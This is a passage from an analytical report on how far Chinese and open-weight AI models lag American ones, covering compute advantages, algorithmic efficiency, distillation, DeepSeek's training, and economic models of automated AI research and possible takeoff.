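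The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled datasets, which means only that the closed model was not significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. With the slope from Ho and colleagues, 8 points correspond to about eight times as much effective compute, and the other slopes give 6 to 18 times.

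Other estimates use different tests. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched an American model 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two later figures, one from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

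| Source | Date (2026 unless stated) | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 (2.9 from trend lines) |
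| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 (6.1 from trend lines) |
| Epoch AI | September | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber capabilities | 6–7 |

Some analysts express the US-China gap as a percentage, which doesn't convert into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, based on ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 in a ranking by human preference. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to both would shrink the percentage even though the models hadn't changed.

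If the leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, the formula predicts a lag of 8 to 10 months with efficiency gains included. The measured lags are mostly shorter. Heffernan reports an IFP analysis in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute implied a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead was about 6.5. IFP attributed the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk gives nearly the same pair of numbers, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also gives a lag of 6.5 months with a 16-fold gap. These estimates are probably not independent, since ChinaTalk refers to IFP's work on distillation. 80,000 Hours also applies the 16-fold figure to all of China's AI computing power rather than only to training compute, and Epoch AI's import count gives a ratio about half as large.

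The size of the unexplained part depends on how fast effective compute grows. IFP's conversion implies growth of about 13-fold a year. At the 26-fold rate implied by Ho and colleagues, a 16-fold advantage is worth only ten months, and the unexplained part falls from 6.5 months to less than four.

### Why followers seem closer than their compute suggests

Followers may put a larger share of their compute into their biggest training run than leaders do. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as its rival but puts 5 percent of it into its biggest run, while the rival puts in 20 percent. The leader's run is then only 2.5 times as large, an advantage worth about four months at the combined rate. The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used almost eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later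 and scored slightly higher.

Copying also shortens the lag. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The formula would put a developer with a tenth of the compute about ten months behind, but DeepSeek was reproducing a known result and took just over four. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a leading model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold. At the combined rate, a threefold reduction would shorten the lag by five months, which would explain most of the difference between the predicted and actual lags. But this help requires a leader to copy, and ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help.

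Some of the mismatch comes from the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on an unpublished software test, and 46 percent to 79 percent on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests. However, testers sometimes access open models through outside hosting companies that run them badly, which would make the private gap look too large.

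Followers' models are useful for practical work as well as good at tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

The gap also differs between skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) called the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, because the model rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind those models on cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network,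 Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the low end of Amodei's range.

Most estimates of China's lag start from release dates and leave out models that the public cannot test, so they miss part of the American lead. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, six weeks before the company released it to selected partners in April 2026. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its release, about twice the gap measured by looking back from Kimi K3 to earlier American models, and thinks more thorough safety testing in America could hide another month. ChinaTalk points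 out that holding models back also deprives Chinese developers of something to copy. Longer delays before release could therefore make the published gap look smaller while the real gap stayed the same or grew.

### Whether the lag is changing

Extending trend lines, scaling01 finds that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would not catch up at all on the ECI. The ECI is probably the better guide to general capability, because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too, and doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years.

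Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The formula makes that plausible. By ChinaTalk's count, chips rented abroad made up over a third of the compute available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025. Losing all of them would multiply the American compute advantage by about 1.6, which at the combined rate would add two months to the present lag of six or seven.

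## Whether more efficient algorithms shrink the advantage

Losing chips puts a follower further behind, but better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the drop came from cheaper computing and the rest from better algorithms. If every capability becomes cheap this quickly, an advantage in chips might seem worth little.

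### Why the largest investor still arrives first

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of rising efficiency. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, a fixed budget buys better performance. The same improvement causes both, so a method that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the largest developer build a better one.

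Their example has three kinds of investor: a large developer trying to build the best model, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic. They give no amounts, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the three can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run, and a new capability would cost $10 billion today. The table shows how many times over each investor could pay for it if the cost falls tenfold every two years.

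| Year | Cost of the capability | Large developer | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | $100 million | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | $1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The large developer gets the capability in year 2, the company in year 4 and the individual in year 8, while the ratios between their budgets stay the same. By year 8, the large developer could pay for the capability a thousand times over, and has presumably spent the money on something better.

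The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that developers use only models they train themselves. The first two assumptions probably make it overestimate how well small developers can compete. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI also published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4's. The third assumption makes the model underestimate how well small developers can compete, since they can download models that others release.

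A lead can still disappear if the task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times as much compute now gains almost no advantage on that task. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, further efficiency gains help only those below it. But in direct contests, a slightly better model may win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading and lawsuits as examples.

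### Where small models catch up and where they don't

The strongest argument that a compute advantage erodes generalizes this point about ceilings. MIT researchers introduced it in 2025, using the phrase "meek models" for models trained on a fixed budget while the leader's budget grows exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, works out when the argument holds.

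It starts from the finding that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls as a power of effective compute:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. Because α is small, halving L takes about 90 times as much compute, by one standard estimate. A developer with little loss left to remove therefore gains little in absolute terms from even a huge increase in compute.

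Suppose that better chips and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by four each year, and that only the leader also triples its spending each year. If the leader and its rival start with equal compute, the gap in loss widens for about three and a half years, until it equals about a fifth of the starting loss. It then narrows to under a tenth of the starting loss after ten years, although the leader by then has 59,000 times as much compute as its rival.

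However, customers don't generally choose a model by its loss. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the gap eventually closes. On measures without a maximum, it closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming fairly regular growth. Very few useful measures rise that slowly. For example, Ho and colleagues' capability scale rises with the logarithm of compute, so a developer on a fixed budget would keep falling further behind on it.

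The gap between leader and follower can therefore shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake on 1 percent of the steps in a task and the leader's on 0.1 percent, and one mistake ruins the task. On tasks of ten steps, the follower succeeds 90 percent of the time and the leader 99 percent. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to one. But the longest task that each can finish half the time grows from 69 to 690 steps for the follower and from 690 to 6,900 for the leader, so the gap in task length grows tenfold.

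The measure that matters depends on how the AI system is used. A programmer who checks its work every few hours needs it to be reliable over that interval and will eventually see little difference between models, while one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the better model. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but an engine with more compute may still beat the phone.

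Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. Controls only delay a rival when a capability has a natural limit, as with helping someone reproduce a known software flaw, where most of the harm comes once a model can do it reliably. Where more capability always helps, controls can sustain a gap. That may be true of how many targets an attacker can hit at once, or how quickly it adapts to a defender. A government that wants to keep a rival below a fixed threshold can therefore only delay it, while one that wants to stay ahead in a continuing contest may succeed.

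The argument is limited as a guide to the next few years because it concerns the long run and assumes that everyone shares in better methods. In the example above, the gap grew for years before it began to close. Fogelson and colleagues, citing work by Mertens and others from 2026, also acknowledge that a leading company may keep its data and discoveries to itself. They say the follower still catches up on measures with a maximum as long as some progress spreads, but it can take much longer. If secrecy cut the follower's yearly gain in the example from fourfold to twofold, the gap after ten years would still be about a third of the starting loss.

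The fixed budget also describes China poorly, because its developers keep adding chips. On a logarithmic scale, the gap widens only if American compute grows faster than China's.

### Who gains most from new methods

The analysis so far has assumed that a new method multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible for the efficiency gains found in an earlier study, which had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

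They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. Using small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they varied components such as the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the move to the Transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

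They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings grew with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, rose from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute levels gave an advantage of 352 times. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by balancing model size and training data better, which also matters more in larger runs. Including smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360 times. The Transformer and the better balance account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

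Small developers gained far less. In training runs about a million times smaller, better methods may have produced a total gain of only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. On average, then, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain from better methods by about 2.3.

This supports the view that algorithmic progress favors whoever has the most compute, but it has limited relevance to the United States and China because developers in both countries already train Transformers at large scale. The comparison between them depends on whether newer methods also work better for the larger developer. Gundlach and colleagues found that undoing most of the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely affected how its performance scaled.

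The result does affect how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. The earlier conversion assumed that efficiency improves over time, regardless of how much compute a developer has. If it improves with scale instead, a follower has to wait for its own compute to grow, and a sevenfold advantage provides a lead of about 15 months rather than 9.

The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The LSTM runs were about a hundred thousand times smaller than the models of 2023, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments also left out training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the progress. It points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars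 on data, so progress through data may favor rich developers even if it doesn't favor those with the most chips.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, place more emphasis on methods that help everyone. They call a method compute-independent if it saves about the same proportion of compute at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large models. They tested several methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the compute the standard version needed to reach a given loss, divided by the compute each method needed, so a figure below one means the method needed more.

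| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (tell the model the order of words) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (reduces memory traffic) | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less for each word) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
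| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers conclude that hardware controls cannot stop all progress, because a country with a fixed stock of chips could still find methods that don't depend on more compute. This seems right, but their tests provide little evidence about how the gains would be divided between large and small developers. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000. The compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model but never beat the standard version. The gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank with size, which the classification doesn't predict. If that trend continued, it would favor small developers.

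The two groups also disagree about mixture-of-experts designs, which neither tested. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that these designs cut compute by a factor of 7 to 11 and work best in very large models. Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of two at any scale. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers use these designs heavily, so even if the larger figure is right, the leader isn't the only one able to use methods that need scale.

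### How fast efficiency improves, and why catching up is faster

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Much of that range arises because the estimates measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
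| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 times (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The most efficient models, without distilled ones | 9 times (3–40) |
| Epoch AI | All training, an author's best guess | 10 times (2–50) |
| MIRI | Catching up to known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency grows about 4 times a year. The Epoch AI author says his own estimate could easily change, but he offers a simple check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

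The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Barnett also works. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

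The rates at individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A commenter on the full version of the post thought this range suggested the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests. Reasoning models also move some computation from training to inference, which a measure of training compute leaves out. The author replied that most of the rates were still well above the 3 times a year in older studies. The commenter agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, so they mostly disagreed about how much higher the figure should be.

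Catching up to the best existing models should be faster than improving on them. A follower knows that the capability is possible and often has some idea of how the leader achieved it. It can also skip approaches that failed and use the leader's model to produce training examples. The leader has none of this help with its next model, so applying the catch-up rate to both sides would exaggerate how fast the leader improves.

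This difference may explain why Chinese models trail by less than expected from their compute. If a follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the compute it needs to match a known model falls twentyfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage delays it by six months, compared with ten months in the earlier calculation, which used a threefold efficiency gain. Six months is close to several of the measured lags, but the estimates are so uncertain that the match could be a coincidence. The follower catches up sooner each time, but it falls behind again whenever the leader produces something new.

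### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that made up for a shortage of chips with better methods. It reported that fully training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about two months on 1,900 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on faster H100s and performed no better.

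The elevenfold difference is evidence of efficiency if DeepSeek's account is accurate, which some people doubt. But the comparison with Llama 3.1 favors DeepSeek, because many observers think Meta used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even if accurate, the $5.6 million leaves out experiments and failed runs. Cunningham estimates that the final run takes up to a fifth of the compute used to develop a leading model. If it took a fifth here, DeepSeek's whole program would have cost about $28 million in chip time, before salaries and data.

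Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. He had an interest in blaming the bans, though the remark also made his company look constrained.

In the leaked investor meeting, held in July 2026, Liang reportedly equated DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training. Even if each B-series chip were three times as fast as an H100, the Huawei chips would be the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes DeepSeek's Nvidia chips.

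How DeepSeek trained its V4 model is still unclear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's chips, but Huawei did not say which stage. DeepSeek could have used them for pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only for later, less demanding work that resembles inference.

Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could plausibly handle much of this later work, but that there is no public evidence they did the pre-training. He thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs, which would fit its failure with R2. V4 is therefore good evidence that a developer can divide its work cleverly between Huawei and Nvidia chips, but weak evidence that it can do without Nvidia's.

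### Distillation as a separate route

Some of the savings that analysts attribute to better algorithms come from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute.

The 3 percent figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. With a more efficient algorithm, BERT itself would have taken less compute to train, and the algorithm's inventor could have used it to build something better than BERT. Distillation, by contrast, mainly reduces the compute needed to reproduce what a stronger model can already do. A follower that relies on distillation can stay close to the leader but needs other methods to move ahead.

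DistilBERT is also an unusually easy case of copying, because its developers had full access to BERT. A Chinese developer copying a closed American model usually sees only the text it produces. American companies can make copying even harder by refusing service to suspicious customers, but they could do little about a rival that independently found a better training method.

Distillation also helps leaders, who use it to make smaller versions of their own models. These models need less compute for inference, which leaves more for serving customers or for research.

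Followers would still have considerable efficiency gains if distillation stopped altogether, because the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues already excludes models they knew were distilled. But if undisclosed copying is common, some of that gain depends on having a leader to copy.

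## Compute as the number of AI researchers once research is automated

Most of the efficiency gains so far have come from human researchers, and a developer can't get more of these people just by buying chips. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a developer can add researchers by buying chips. The number of researchers is then its inference compute divided by the compute that one copy of its model uses.

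### How many researchers a developer could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI used about 480,000 H100e for inference and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That works out to roughly 460 tokens per second for each H100e.

It is harder to say how many tokens amount to a day's research. Epoch AI tried two methods. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Alternatively, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used a third figure, 500,000 tokens, from a benchmark of AI research tasks. (The first author is Alan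 Chan of the research group GovAI, not the Brookings fellow.)

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | Tokens per second, around the clock | Researchers per H100e | Researchers on 480,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 2.8 | 165 | 79 million |
| AI research benchmark | 500,000 | 5.8 | 79 | 38 million |
| METR's tasks, low | 800,000 | 9.3 | 49 | 24 million |
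| METR's tasks, high | 8 million | 93 | 5 | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined its two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Chan and colleagues started from a lower token total and got about 20 million, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading developers together employ perhaps 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

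The true number could be near the bottom of these ranges or below it. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing speed by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers. Research agents also reread long files, which in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 example cut the number of tokens that chips could generate by a factor of 40. The calculation assumes, too, that a model can do everything a researcher does, which no current model can.

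Comparing rivals removes most of this uncertainty. If both run equally efficient models, the ratio of their researchers equals the ratio of their inference compute, because the number of tokens per researcher cancels out. If the leader's model needs only half as many tokens for the same work, the leader's advantage doubles.

Better methods let a developer run more AI researchers on the same number of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that inference efficiency grows about tenfold a year and inference compute grows at least 2.5-fold, which together would multiply the number of AI researchers by at least 25 each year. A developer could also use the extra compute to run fewer but smarter models, or to give each one longer to think.

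### Why experiments need chips too

AI researchers, human or automated, test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

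A developer with automated researchers must divide its chips between running the researchers and running their experiments. If it ran too many researchers, they would spend their time waiting for results. More thinking can replace some experiments, because a researcher who plans carefully wastes fewer of them. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compared Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting with a version that reasoned more. The version that reasoned more was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, at 53 percent higher total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

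Automated researchers and their experiments run on the same stock of chips. A developer with five times as many chips as its rival can run five times as many researchers and give each one as much compute for experiments as the rival does. The rival might compensate by hiring more or better people, but this helps less as software does more of the research.

### The standard research model

Economists who study this question mostly start from the same equation for the speed of progress:

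Speed = θ × A^(1−β) × F(L, E)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and speed is how much A rises per month. L is research labor from both people and AI systems, and E is the compute available for experiments. F combines L and E into total research effort, and doubles if both double. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up as effort increases. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times the effort only doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder it becomes to find further improvements as methods get better, and θ is a constant.

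When AI systems supply the labor, L depends on A. If a new method halves the compute each copy needs, a developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies look for further improvements. Suppose experiments are never a limit. Each doubling of A then doubles the research effort, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger, which happens when the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, exceeds 1. A takeoff could then happen through software improvements alone.

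Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average values behind those estimates, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 from computer chess and 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52).

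These ranges extend well below and above 1, so the data cannot show whether a software-only takeoff is possible. The data also come from years when compute grew quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent gains from better methods may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high.

### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop a takeoff

The most disputed part of the argument is the assumption that experiments never limit research progress. If a developer's number of chips stays the same while its automated workforce grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

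The AI Futures Project expects this to slow a takeoff a great deal but not stop it. It estimates that a workforce a thousand times larger, all as productive as the best human researchers, would make progress 25 times faster. That implies an exponent of 0.47 on labor, if the exponent is the same at every workforce size. Each doubling of the workforce would add 38 percent to the speed, and four times as many equally good researchers would almost double it, so the project dismisses Chinese talent more strongly than its own estimate supports.

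Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether labor can substitute for experiments. If it can, enough researchers can always make up for a shortage of compute by designing and choosing experiments better, and a software-only takeoff is possible when r is above 1. If labor and experiments are complements, the compute available for experiments limits research effort, however many researchers there are. A takeoff would then require new ideas to become easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off a takeoff.

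They tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the response of these companies shows how easily they could replace one with the other. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two inputs are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

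Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes. Their second version assumed that useful experiments must grow in size along with the largest models, so a given amount of compute supports fewer of them each year. That version gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

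Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every developer's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments a developer could run, which the second version needed to measure. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments also suggests that a third was far too low, although "research" may not mean the same thing in both cases.

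The main question is whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers could work on improving extrapolation. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so small tests would have understated it.

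The size of experiments also affects how much a compute lead helps. Suppose experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest model. If a leader with five times as many chips as its rival also trains models five times as large, each of its experiments uses five times as much compute, so it can run no more of them than its rival. The leader would have better models but would not find new methods any faster.

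Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in a model adds to research effort, rather than estimating how the two inputs combine. They estimate that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, is equivalent to about 15 percent more effective compute. They also assume that efficiency has grown about as fast as the research effort behind it. If so, each point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent for that increase to produce the next point.

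Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the actual speedup is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude, and models had gained 16 points since the company released its first coding agent. Both the 9 percent figure and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably below 9 percent. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 9 points to the index, as Ho and colleagues' results imply, the threshold rises to about 26 percent. However, the average includes older models that helped research very little, and the contribution of each new point is probably rising.

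Time could limit progress even with plenty of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. If many discoveries must come one after another, the exponent λ falls as the workforce grows, and the side with more chips gains less.

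### When AI can do only part of the research

Tadepalli also models the period before full automation, when people still have to do some of the tasks. More compute helps only with the automated tasks, so the tasks left to people limit total output. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise total research output to only about six times what people could produce alone.

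The table applies Tadepalli's formula to two rivals with equal numbers of human researchers. The leader has enough inference compute to run 1,000 AI researchers per human researcher, and the follower has enough for 200. The table shows output relative to that of people working without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Follower's research output | Leader's research output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
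| 50% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.03 times |
| 90% | 104 | 207 | 2.0 times |
| 99% | 200 | 959 | 4.8 times |

A fivefold advantage in inference compute therefore helps very little when AI can do half the work, but has almost its full effect when AI can do nearly all of it. The figures depend on how easily extra work on one task can replace missing work on another. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 for this. The formula leaves out experiments and training, where a leader's extra chips help even without automation.

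Compute may therefore quickly become much more important to research as AI learns to do the last tasks. Tadepalli thinks capability is improving fast enough for this, and that efficiency is the more likely obstacle to a takeoff. In simulations that varied six uncertain inputs, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for a software-only takeoff in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of a takeoff, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

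### How the advantage turns into a longer lead

Suppose that research is fully automated, that two developers start with equally good methods, and that nothing leaks between them. The leader has R times as much compute and splits it between researchers and experiments in the same proportions as the follower. It then has R times as many researchers and R times as much compute for experiments, so its research effort is R times as large at any given level of efficiency. By the research equation, it progresses R^λ times as fast as the follower at that level. Both must pass through the same levels, so the follower takes R^λ times as long to reach any of them. How quickly ideas get harder to find doesn't affect this ratio, because it slows both developers by the same factor at each level.

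If R is 5 and λ is 0.5, the follower takes 2.2 times as long, so it reaches the leader's 12-month level after about 27 months.

| Leader's compute advantage | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 27 months | 60 months |
| 10 times | 21 months | 38 months | 120 months |

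Here the gap in months grows in proportion to the time since the start, because each side has to make its own discoveries. It stayed constant in the earlier formula, where both sides used the same methods. With R at 5 and λ at 0.5, the follower needs an extra 15 months to match the leader's first year of progress and an extra 30 to match the first two years.

No one has measured λ for a developer's whole compute stock. The AI Futures Project's 0.47 covers labor alone, with experiments fixed, so the exponent for labor and experiments together should be higher. The estimates that Chan and colleagues average give 1.40 for labor, so doubling the workforce would more than double the speed. With a fivefold advantage, the leader's 12 months would become 25 months with an exponent of 0.47 and 114 months with an exponent of 1.40.

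The other assumptions matter just as much:

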